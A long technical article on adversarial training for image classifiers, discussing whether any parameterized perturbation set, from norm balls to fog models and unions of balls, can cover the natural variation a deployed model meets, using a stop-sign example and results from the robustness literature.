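# Whether any parameterized threat model can cover natural variation

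## Worst-case training, perturbation sets and natural variation

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, above all image classifiers, withstand changes to their inputs. Engineers specify a set of permitted changes. During training, a search algorithm looks in that set for the change that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the changed input. Researchers developed the method to defend against deliberate tampering and later extended it to rotation, fog and other everyday changes. Once a model is in use, its inputs also vary in ways that nobody specified, and researchers dispute whether any set described by a list of parameters could contain all of these changes.

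### The training problem

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, here an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "stop sign". Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, $\theta$, which ordinary training adjusts to keep the average loss low. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the classifier is about $x$ when the correct label is $y$. After ordinary training, the classifier can be very accurate and still change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. An input built to cause an error is an adversarial example.

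Any claim that a classifier withstands tampering needs a threat model, which specifies the kind of tampering and who is doing it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be broad, such as causing any wrong label, or narrow, such as getting a malicious program past a detector, where the attacker may gain nothing from having a harmless program flagged. Knowledge ranges from full access to the weights to a limited number of queries. Capabilities are the changes the attacker can make. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. An attack from outside the stated threat model may show that a defence has little practical use, but it does not break the defence.

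Weather and wear involve no adversary, so a threat model for them specifies only the possible changes, not an adversary's goals or knowledge. The perturbation set $S(x)$ is the set of changed versions of $x$ that the threat model allows. Most early work took it to be a norm ball, meaning all images within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. This distance is the largest change to any single pixel value under the L-infinity norm, and the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) under the L2 norm.

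Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training as a single optimization problem. With $D$ for the distribution that supplies the training examples, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds, for each image, the permitted version with the highest loss. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this highest loss small on average.

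Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent. The algorithm starts at a random point in the ball. It then repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest), takes a short step in that direction, and, if the step leaves the ball, moves back to the nearest point in it. In their experiments, 100,000 random starts around the same image ended at very similar losses, which they took as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients would not find a much higher loss.

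Their network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, kept 46%. Both figures are robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the attack could find in $S(x)$. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no change in $S(x)$ fools the network on that image, but this guarantees nothing about changes outside $S(x)$.

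The formula also allows perturbation sets other than a norm ball. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) keeps the minimization and the maximization but generates the changed image with a function $A(x, d)$, whose parameters $d$ range over a bounded region. A perturbation set made this way is a parametric family. Rotation needs one parameter, an angle between 0 and $2\pi$. The norm ball is the special case $A(x,d) = x + d$ with the size of $d$ at most $\epsilon$, and it has as many parameters as the image has pixel values.

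### One road sign, three sets

A colour photograph of a stop sign 30 metres away on a clear day, cropped to 100 by 100 pixels, consists of 30,000 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright).

An L-infinity ball around this photograph might have $\epsilon = 8/255$, about 0.03, the bound that Robey (2024) uses for CIFAR10 in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Each of the 30,000 numbers can then move up or down by up to 0.03, independently of the rest. The ball contains an enormous number of images, nearly all of which look to a person like the same clean sign with faint noise. But it excludes some other changes that a person would hardly notice. For example, sliding the picture sideways by one pixel turns red into white along the edge of every letter, which changes some of the numbers there by far more than 0.03.

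A fog family needs only two parameters. Robey and colleagues wrote that no analytic model describes how to change the weather in an image, which is too strong for fog, since an approximate optical model has been in wide use for years. In the version that Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, apply to driving scenes, a pixel $p$ with clear-weather value $J_p$ and distance $z_p$ from the camera becomes

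$$I_p = J_p\,t_p + a\,(1 - t_p), \qquad t_p = e^{-\beta z_p}$$

Here $t_p$ is the fraction of the scene's light that gets through, $\beta$ is the density of the fog and $a$ is the brightness of the fog itself. Visibility is roughly $3/\beta$. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below one kilometre, so $\beta$ starts at 0.003 per metre. Mohamed and Huang derived a range for $a$ of about 0.64 to 0.86 from more than 2,000 photographs of real daytime fog.

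Suppose visibility is 150 metres and $a$ is 0.75. Then $\beta$ is 0.02, about 55% of the sign's light reaches the camera, and a dark pixel rises from 0.10 to 0.39. This increase is more than nine times what the L-infinity ball permits. Even the thinnest haze that counts as fog shifts the same pixel by about 0.05, so for this photograph the ball and the fog family have no image in common. The fog family is also tiny compared with the ball, because it is a two-dimensional surface in a space of 30,000 dimensions. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that the optical model takes the fog to be uniform and its brightness to be constant across the scene, which generally holds only by day. The family therefore excludes drifting banks of fog lit by headlamps.

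Two Chinese collections of road-sign photographs listed in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) include dirty lenses, reflections, shadow, rain, haze, blur and partly hidden signs. Over a year on the road, a camera could also encounter low sun, a sticker on a sign, or a new sign design with different lettering. None of these changes the correct label. Natural variation is the full collection of label-preserving changes that occur in deployment, together with how often each occurs. Dirt may be there every week in winter, while a redesign may come once in twenty years. Nobody has a formula for this collection, and a written perturbation set's coverage is how much of it the set contains. A missing sign, or a stop sign printed on a pedestrian's shirt, is a different kind of problem because the correct answer has changed too.

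### What a robustness figure measures

Published robustness figures differ in how they score a model over a set of changes. A worst-case figure counts an image as correct only if the model survives every change the attack finds. An average-case figure draws changes at random and reports how often the model is right. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines the average-case quantity, for a distribution $C$ of corruptions $c$, as

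$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr\nolimits_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

where $C$ should approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. The benchmark from that paper, ImageNet-C, settles for something cruder: 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow and fog, at five severities each. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) points out that five preset values per parameter leave the range between them untested, and reports a gap in robustness that the presets had hidden.

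The figures also differ in where the changes come from, regardless of the scoring. A synthetic corruption is an edit to an existing image. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, used visual-effects software to put road signs under 12 conditions at five levels of severity. Their haze is a stack of gradient, smoothing, exposure, brightness and contrast filters that they positioned by hand in each frame. It has little to do with the optical formula above, so two datasets that both include "haze" can contain quite different images.

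A natural distribution shift, by contrast, arises when people collect real data in new conditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares synthetic corruptions with collected datasets such as ObjectNet, whose makers photographed household objects in unusual positions and settings. Edited images cost less to gather, so researchers often use them as a substitute for natural ones, as *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) observes. Accuracy on ImageNet-C measures average-case performance under synthetic changes, plain accuracy on ObjectNet measures average-case performance under natural ones, and robust accuracy in a norm ball measures worst-case performance under synthetic ones. Only experiments can show whether robust accuracy in a norm ball says much about performance on photos taken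 through a dirty lens.

The preferable scoring depends on what produces the changes. An adversary needs only one $x'$ in $S(x)$ that the model gets wrong, and one who can search for such an error can reuse it, however small a part of the set these errors occupy. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a directed search may find it quickly.

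For natural variation, the relevant quantity is the probability of error when $x'$ comes from the deployment distribution, weighted by the harm each error causes, because no adversary is searching for the worst case. A fleet that reads a million signs a day would meet the one-in-a-billion failure about once every three years. That may still be too often if the failure is a misread stop sign, but the designer can compare it with other risks, and a common failure that does little harm can deserve attention first.

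Carlini and colleagues see a use for worst-case testing even where no adversary exists, because a system that a determined attacker cannot make fail is unlikely to fail by chance. This inference is sound for chance events inside the set that the attacker searched.

### Doubts about the norm ball

By 2018, robustness had come to mean robustness within a norm ball. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) noted that the literature often treated "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" as interchangeable. It added that speech researchers had instead prioritized street noise and background chatter over malicious audio, because those problems were always present and still unsolved.

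In July of that year, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* which real attackers are confined to a norm ball. They found more than fifty papers on defences that assumed the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may add a perturbation up to a given size. Many of these papers cited security as the reason, so Gilmer and colleagues sorted actual attacks by what the attacker is free to do. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop it or film it off a television screen. A spammer composes the whole message and only has to deliver the advertisement. Someone who steals a smartphone can hold anything in front of its face-recognition camera. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, but found no compelling example.

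The stop sign, a common example in that literature, is unconvincing by this standard. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind can also knock signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

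They tested their point on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, at the time the best defence under the standard rules. When an attacker could change background pixels freely while leaving the digit legible, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of six attempts before an error. Both attacks go far outside the perturbation ball, so neither breaks the defence in the sense of Carlini and colleagues, but they show that the ball had little to do with whether a person could still read the digit.

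Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in part. He had helped introduce the norm-ball problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solutions would generalize, and he still thought it useful as basic research. He also rejected the idea that the number of errors a model makes determines how secure it is. He wrote that the frequency of errors is what counts in ordinary learning, but in security it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat. He proposed weighting the two concerns by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a variant of adversarial training beats an undefended model only if attackers who stay within the norm bound are present at least 7.1% of the time.

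In a 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, conceded that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well. They defended them as a precise exercise, arguing that a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This argument supports robustness within the ball as a minimum requirement but leaves open what would be sufficient. Robey and colleagues responded in 2020 by keeping worst-case training but replacing the ball with families that describe snow, lighting and other natural changes. Their approach requires an accurate model of how the data vary.

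## The argument from unlisted factors and what full coverage would require

The families of natural changes that Robey and colleagues put in place of the norm ball have edges too, and Robey claims robustness only to the variation that the generating function captures. A car trained on fog and snow may still meet a lens splashed with mud. Mud is then an unlisted factor, meaning a source of natural variation that no parameter of the threat model represents. The case against ever-wider sets has three premises and a conclusion:

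1. Worst-case training gives assurance only about inputs in the specified set.
2. Every usable set omits some natural variation.
3. Robustness on the set does not reliably reach what the set omits.
4. Widening the set therefore moves its boundary without removing the exposure to what lies outside.

The parts of this argument come from different papers, some of them by researchers who build wider sets themselves.

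The premise about assurance comes from Carlini and colleagues, who hold that a defence gives no assurance outside its stated threat model. This is close to a truth of logic. The training objective depends only on the model's answers inside the sets $S(x)$, so someone could take a perfectly robust network, scramble its answers everywhere else and leave the objective unchanged. Extending the assurance beyond those sets requires a further assumption about the network, for instance that its answers vary smoothly. The premise even implies slightly too much assurance inside the sets, because a robustness figure reflects only the attacks somebody tried, unless a proof covers the whole set.

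Wong and Kolter (2020) write in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* that real attacks and general notions of robustness are often "virtually impossible to write down as a formal set of equations". *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) introduces four new families of attack, including fog and snow, and describes them as not exhaustive. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) observes that real-world datasets contain natural shifts that may go unnoticed. An unnoticed shift is worse than a known gap in the list because nobody knows to add it.

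A more basic problem is that a perturbation set contains only changed versions of an existing image. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such a threat model has to specify where the starting image comes from. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a classifier for abnormal lung scans, trained on scans from before 2019. A scan of a patient with COVID-19 is not a blurred or rotated version of any scan in that collection. A stop sign with a new design raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Refuting the coverage premise would require one usable set that contains all the natural variation of one realistic task.

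The premise about transfer is empirical, and consistent gains on factors that the designers withheld from training would refute it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), a digit classifier trained against pixel changes of up to 0.3 was 92% accurate on test digits under attacks of that size and 7% accurate when the limit rose to 0.4. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work in which robustness to synthetic changes correlated only weakly with robustness to natural shift, at least for models trained from scratch. Carlini and colleagues' argument for worst-case testing without an adversary counts somewhat against the premise.

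The premises about coverage and transfer imply that some exposure always remains, but not that widening the set achieves nothing. Whether this stronger reading of the conclusion is even roughly true depends on how common the unlisted inputs are.

### What a covering set would have to do

Taken literally, the claim that no parameterized set covers natural variation is false. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Let $S(x)$ be the set of all such images, with the pixel values as the parameters. This set is bounded, can be defined in one line, and contains every photograph that any camera will ever produce at that resolution.

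A threat model in which $S(x)$ contains every image is also useless. Adversarial training requires every image in $S(x)$ to receive the label of $x$, so a classifier that is robust at a photograph of a stop sign would have to label every image "stop sign". This means only a constant classifier can be robust at even one image, and on ten equally frequent digits its accuracy is 10%. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, describe the same problem from the attacker's side. An unrestricted attacker needs to find only one misclassified image $x'$ and can then present it in place of every input. If the defender marks $x'$ as suspicious, the attacker can add a little noise to it, and so on.

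Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this result by allowing the classifier to decline to answer and giving it the unlabelled test inputs before it chooses which ones to decline. Their algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier $h$. It then searches for other classifiers that agree with $h$ on the training data but often disagree with it on the test inputs, and it declines the inputs on which they disagree. For training distribution $P$ and any test distribution $Q$, however different, the guarantee bounds the sum of the rate at which the classifier declines inputs from $P$ and the rate at which it answers wrongly on inputs from $Q$. The bound involves no perturbation set and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples.

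The guarantee sets no absolute limit on how many inputs from $Q$ the classifier declines. The rate of declined inputs on $Q$ can exceed the rate on $P$ by as much as the statistical distance between the two distributions, and if they do not overlap, the classifier may decline every input from $Q$. In one experiment, a model trained on lower-case letters was tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters and declined mostly the capitals. Declining unfamiliar inputs works well for a clinic that can send the occasional scan to a radiologist, but a car that declines to read signs in unfamiliar weather must still act at the junction. The guarantee also assumes that the correct labelling stays the same between training and use.

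For a model that must always answer, the defensible version of the coverage premise is that no set meets three demands at once. Write $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the correct label of $x$, $N(x)$ for its natural variants, and $S^*(x)$ for all images whose correct label is $\mathcal{O}(x)$. The set has to be covering and label-preserving, which means

$$N(x) \subseteq S(x) \subseteq S^*(x),$$

and it has to be tractable, meaning that a search can find its worst members fast enough to train on them. Any two of these are easy to satisfy together. The set that contains only $x$ is label-preserving and tractable. The set of all images is covering and trivial to search. The set $S^*(x)$ is covering and label-preserving, but nobody can write it down. Whether one set could satisfy all three is an open question. The arguments against it differ a good deal in strength.

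### Zero volume and 10^20 combinations

One argument comes from geometry, though it proves very little about natural variation. The images produced by a smooth function with fewer parameters than the image has pixel values fill zero volume in the space of images, just as a sheet of paper without thickness fills none of a room. An image drawn uniformly at random from all possible images therefore has zero probability of lying in the fog family, or in a thousand such families combined. But almost every image drawn this way is coloured static, which is not what cameras produce.

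Natural variation may occupy as little volume as the families meant to cover it. A photograph of a sign depends on the light, the weather, the lens and the position of the camera. If a moderate number of physical quantities determines the image, the natural variants also fill zero volume. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that the existence of a robust classifier depends on the data concentrating on subsets of small volume.

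Exact containment is also unnecessary. Wong and Kolter define coverage with a tolerance. For an image $x$ and an observed variant $\tilde{x}$, the set covers $\tilde{x}$ at error $\delta$ if it contains some $x'$ with $d(x', \tilde{x}) \leq \delta$, where $d$ is a distance such as the mean squared difference between pixel values. A set without volume can meet this standard for every variant. But the tolerance is harmless only if the classifier assigns $x'$ and $\tilde{x}$ the same label, and adversarial examples are pairs of nearby images that get different labels. A designer could address this by combining the two kinds of set. If a fog family reproduced every real fog photograph of the stop sign to within 0.03 in each pixel value, training against fog followed by an L-infinity perturbation of that size would cover the real photographs. The hard part is getting a family that close to the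 real images, and counting dimensions is irrelevant to whether this can be done.

The other argument from size is that factors combine in too many ways to check. If a threat model lists twenty factors, such as fog density, sun angle and dirt on the lens, and each can take ten levels, there are $10^{20}$ combinations. A computer that checked a million images per second would need about three million years to check every combination for a single photograph.

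Worst-case training, however, follows gradients instead of checking every combination. Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers against L-infinity balls with 784 parameters, one per pixel, using 40 gradient steps per image. When they added rotation and translation, they sampled ten such movements at random for each training image. At test time they tried all possible movements, which is feasible for a few parameters but not for twenty. The strength of the combinatorial argument therefore depends on whether gradients can find the bad combinations.

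It also depends on how failures arise. If each factor causes errors on its own, 200 tests per photograph find them all. If failures need two factors together, such as low sun on a dirty lens, testing every pair at every combination of levels takes 19,000. Only failures that need many factors at once require the astronomical number of tests. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* offers some evidence that difficulty does not depend only on the number of factors. In its experiments, spurious correlation, where a feature such as the background happens to correlate with the label in the training data, was harder for models than other kinds of shift, even several of them combined. The combinatorial argument is about whether designers can train on the factors they have listed. Even a fast search over those twenty factors would never produce mud if mud is not one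 of them.

### Why an exact set would amount to a classifier

The strongest argument concerns the requirement that the set preserve labels. Głuch and Urbanke observe that researchers struggle to define which images are equivalent because they expect the model to learn this from data. A designer who could define the equivalence in advance would have little need for the model.

Tramèr and colleagues formalized a version of this idea as a lemma. They assume an oracle $\mathcal{O}$ that gives every image its true label, or a "garbage" label if the image shows none of the classes. They call a distance function $d$ aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so that $d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$ whenever $\mathcal{O}(x) = \mathcal{O}(x_1) \neq \mathcal{O}(x_2)$. According to the lemma, constructing an aligned distance function is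 as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input.

The proof shows that an aligned distance and a perfect classifier can each be built from the other. Given an aligned distance, a classifier can store one example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest one. Alignment guarantees that this label is correct. Given a perfect classifier, a distance that is 0 when two images get the same label and 1 otherwise is aligned.

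The lemma's reasoning about distance functions also applies to sets. Someone who could test whether an image belongs to $S^*(x)$ could label any image by storing one example per class and checking which example's set contains the image. Conversely, a perfect classifier makes the membership test trivial. Writing down the exact set of label-preserving changes is therefore equivalent to solving the classification problem.

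The result concerns only sets that are right on all inputs, including images that no camera would ever produce, so it does not rule out a set that is right nearly everywhere. A designer can also use any set between $N(x)$ and $S^*(x)$, without needing all of $S^*(x)$, which contains every photograph of every stop sign in the world. Changing an image can be much easier than recognizing what it shows. Someone who adds fog to a photograph of a stop sign knows that the new image shows a stop sign, because the label comes with the original.

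The second opening is narrow. If a parametric family covered the natural variants of a modest number of stored photographs, one could classify a new image by searching for the photograph and parameters that reproduce it. The search would be long, but it would give a very good classifier for natural images. The lemma therefore gives good reason to expect that a family as easy to write as the fog formula will fall short of full coverage on any hard classification task. This reasoning doesn't apply to a camera above a conveyor belt in a windowless factory, where the task may be easy enough for an engineer to write a classifier by hand.

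### When the set is too small and too large at once

Tramèr and colleagues also worked out what happens when the set does not follow the true class boundaries. The usual adversarial example, which they call sensitivity-based, is a small change that alters the model's prediction but not the true label. An invariance-based adversarial example is a change within the permitted size that alters the true label but not the model's prediction. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models that are too invariant still classify it as a 3.

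For an image $x$ with label $y$, they define the size of the smallest change that gives it another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

where $\bot$ is the garbage label. Suppose the norm is misaligned around $x$, so that some image of the same class lies farther away than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. If the radius of the training ball is at most $\varepsilon^*(x)$, that image lies outside the ball and training does nothing to protect it. If the radius is larger, the ball includes an image of another class, and a model that is robust on the whole ball must get that image wrong. No choice of radius avoids both problems.

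They tested this on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because models there reach high robustness in fairly large balls. Their algorithm made invariance-based examples by taking digits of other classes, rotating, shifting and resizing them slightly, picking the one closest to the target image, and moving the target towards it within the permitted distance. One author also altered 50 digits by hand with an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original. With pixel changes of up to 0.4, the algorithm succeeded on 37 of 100 digits, and the hand-made changes succeeded 88% of the time.

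The most telling case was a classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy under any pixel changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, as the proof implied, but matched what people now saw only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, they matched what people saw 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it certified that the model's answer would stay the same under pixel changes that sometimes changed the right answer.

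Robust models also did worse than a model without defences. On the digits whose label people had changed under a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with the same limit never did. Tramèr and colleagues explain how a model can be this insensitive and still score well on ordinary test data. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned, so crude features predict the label within the dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels correlates with the digit 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel does not alter it much. Training against rotations and shifts as well as pixel changes made the models agree with people more often, but those trained for large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

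Most of these measurements come from one small dataset of digits, and Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on photographs only once models there become robust at larger radii. As signs of it, they cite CIFAR10 photographs that morph from one class towards another when pixel values change by 32/255, or about 0.13. In the stop sign example, fog with 150 metres of visibility raised a dark pixel by 0.29. An L-infinity ball wide enough to include that image would need more than twice the radius at which classes begin to blend, and would still exclude denser fog. Widening the ball is therefore not a workable way to cover weather. A fog family includes the same image without letting every pixel change independently, which is the main reason to prefer structured families to larger balls.

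### Limits that remain with a perfect generator

The obstacles so far come from not knowing the set. Suppose instead that someone had a generator $g$ that described the data completely. It would turn a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, into an image $g(z)$, and its images would occur with exactly the frequencies of natural images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) showed in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that even then there is an upper limit on how robust any classifier can be.

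They measure the robustness of an image $x = g(z)$ by $r_{\text{in}}(x)$, its distance to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently. Let $g$ be smooth with constant $L$, so that moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, and let no class make up more than half the data. Then for every classifier

$$\Pr\big(r_{\text{in}}(x) \leq \eta\big) \;\geq\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

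With $\eta = 2L$, the right-hand side is about 0.83, so more than four in five images have another image within $2L$ that receives a different label. If one rescales the images so that their average length equals that of $z$, this average is at least $\sqrt{d-1}$. With $L = 1$, a change of $2L$ is then about a fifth of the average length for $d = 100$ and a fiftieth for $d = 10{,}000$.

The limit already appears when a classifier divides the $z$-space in two by the sign of the first coordinate. The distance from $z$ to the border is the absolute value of that coordinate, which is below 2 in about 95% of draws whatever the value of $d$. The length of $z$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so the border gets closer relative to that length as $d$ increases. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other division into equal halves keeps the points farther from the border.

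The theorem counts any change in the classifier's answer as a failure, even where the true class changes too. A perfect classifier must change its answer at the true border between classes, so for such a classifier the theorem describes how close together the classes lie. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the bound needs no smoothness assumption if distance is measured in $z$ instead of in the image. Applied to the true labelling function, the bound implies that for more than 80% of images, a step of length 2 or less in $z$ leads to an image of another class. The typical length of $z$ is about 10 when $d = 100$. So even with a flawless generator, a ball in $z$ large enough to hold much variation would not preserve labels.

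The theorem rules out covering natural variation with a large ball around $z$ on the assumption that the generator keeps the class fixed. This limit does not apply to a family that moves only in chosen directions. Fog density, for example, can vary over its whole range without turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign, and the theorem does not forbid a set built from many such directions.

So far, the result matters little in practice as a limit on ordinary classifiers. For CIFAR10, with a generator that has 100 inputs, the theorem predicts that a quarter of images have a label-changing perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's length. The adversarially trained network that Fawzi and colleagues tested reached that failure rate at 0.2%, one-fiftieth of that size, so its weakness had other causes. The bound also concerns the size of a change, not whether people can see it. Fawzi and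 colleagues conclude that if human vision does withstand small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. Pal and colleagues similarly argue that, given how robust people are, results on unavoidable adversarial examples can be too general to apply to natural data.

### Counting the errors that remain

Full coverage is thus out of reach for hard visual tasks, as far as anyone can tell. It does not follow that widening a set is futile. Let $u$ be the share of deployment inputs that involve an unlisted factor, $e_L$ the error rate on the listed inputs and $e_U$ the error rate on the unlisted ones. The total error rate is

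$$e = (1 - u)\,e_L + u\,e_U$$

Suppose 5% of inputs are unlisted and the model gets 60% of those wrong, while worst-case training cuts its error on the rest from 4% to 1%. The following table works through this example and some variations. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Unlisted share | Listed error | Unlisted error | Total error | Part of total from unlisted inputs |
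|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before worst-case training | 5% | 4% | 60% | 6.8% | 44% |
| After it | 5% | 1% | 60% | 3.95% | 76% |
| Perfect on listed inputs | 5% | 0% | 60% | 3.0% | 100% |
| A new factor joins the list | 3% | 1% | 60% | 2.77% | 65% |
| Training also helps on unlisted inputs | 5% | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 68% |

The training removed over 40% of all errors, which is a large gain. About three quarters of the remaining errors come from unlisted inputs, so more work on the same list would help little. Even with no errors on listed inputs, the error rate would be 3%.

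Adding a factor that covers two of the five percentage points of unlisted inputs lowers overall error more than perfecting the old list would, provided that the model learns to handle the new factor as well as the others. Widening the list therefore does more than move the boundary, because the error rate on newly covered inputs falls from 60% to 1%. A model that must withstand more kinds of change may get worse at each, but in the example, adding the factor still lowers overall error as long as the error rate on listed inputs stays below about 2.2%. Returns also diminish, because designers tend to list the most common factors first and each further one covers fewer inputs. A sign redesign that happens once in twenty years may never be worth adding as a parameter.

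The strong reading of the conclusion, that widening the set gains nothing, does fit one situation, in which an adversary chooses the inputs. The formula treats $u$ as fixed, but an adversary can set it. An attacker who knows that mud is missing from the list will send only muddy images, and can keep resending one that the model gets wrong. The error rate then approaches 100%, whether unlisted inputs were 5% or 0.05% of normal traffic. Against such an attacker, a wider set helps only by making the remaining gaps harder to find or exploit.

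Unlisted natural inputs can arrive in clusters, even though no adversary is searching for gaps in the list. Goldwasser and colleagues make this point about COVID-19, which brought many new scans of a similar kind within a short time. If 5% of a fleet's inputs over a year are unlisted, they may all come from a few places on a few days, when they make up most of the inputs there. Suppose volcanic ash, an unlisted factor, affects 60% of the signs that one city's cars encounter one morning. Their error rate that morning is 36%, though the fleet's annual rate is still 3.95%.

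## Wider sets: unions, perceptual distance and learned variation

The simplest way to widen a perturbation set is to join it to another one and train on both. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* with the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norm balls. The L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so it allows large changes to a few pixels. The training problem stays the same, except that the inner maximization is now over the union of the three balls.

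### Training on several sets at once

Two simple methods run a separate attack in each of the three balls. The maximum method trains on the result with the highest loss, while the average method trains on all three. Both take about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and neither uses the result of one attack to improve another.

Maini and colleagues proposed a single attack that moves between the balls, which they call multi steepest descent. Let $\delta^{(t)}$ be the change to the image after $t$ steps, $v_p$ the step that raises the loss fastest under norm $p$, and $P_p$ the operation that moves a point back to the nearest point of ball $p$. At each step the attack computes one candidate per norm and keeps the one with the highest loss:

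$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = P_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L\big(\theta,\, x + \delta_p^{(t+1)},\, y\big)$$

The table gives their robust accuracies on MNIST, in per cent, with radii of 0.3 for L-infinity, 2.0 for L2 and 10 for L1. An image counts towards the last column only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
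|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| L2 only | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| L1 only | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| All, maximum method | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| All, average method | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| All, multi steepest descent | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

Models trained on one ball have almost no robustness against the union. Multi steepest descent raises accuracy against the union to 58.4%, but on each ball it is less accurate than the model trained on that ball alone, by 28 points on L-infinity and by 1 to 5 points on the others. Tramèr and Boneh had already studied such trade-offs in theory and in experiments, and also found that the L-infinity ball interferes with the other two on MNIST.

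The tradeoff was different on CIFAR10, where the combined model reached 47.0% accuracy against the union. It scored less than 3 points below the L-infinity specialist on L-infinity attacks and outperformed the L2 specialist on L2 attacks. However, its accuracy on unchanged photographs was 81.1%, compared with 90.2% for the model trained on the L2 ball alone.

The model trained only on the L1 ball was not robust even within that ball. It classified 69.1% of CIFAR10 images correctly under the gradient attack used in its training, but 7.9% once the testers added other attacks of the same size, because it had learned to withstand only one search algorithm. The simple methods for unions had a milder form of this problem on MNIST, where attacks that don't use gradients found errors that gradient attacks had missed. The simple methods were also hard to tune. Only 10% of the configurations tried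 for the maximum method exceeded 40% accuracy against the union, while about 40% of the runs with multi steepest descent exceeded 50%.

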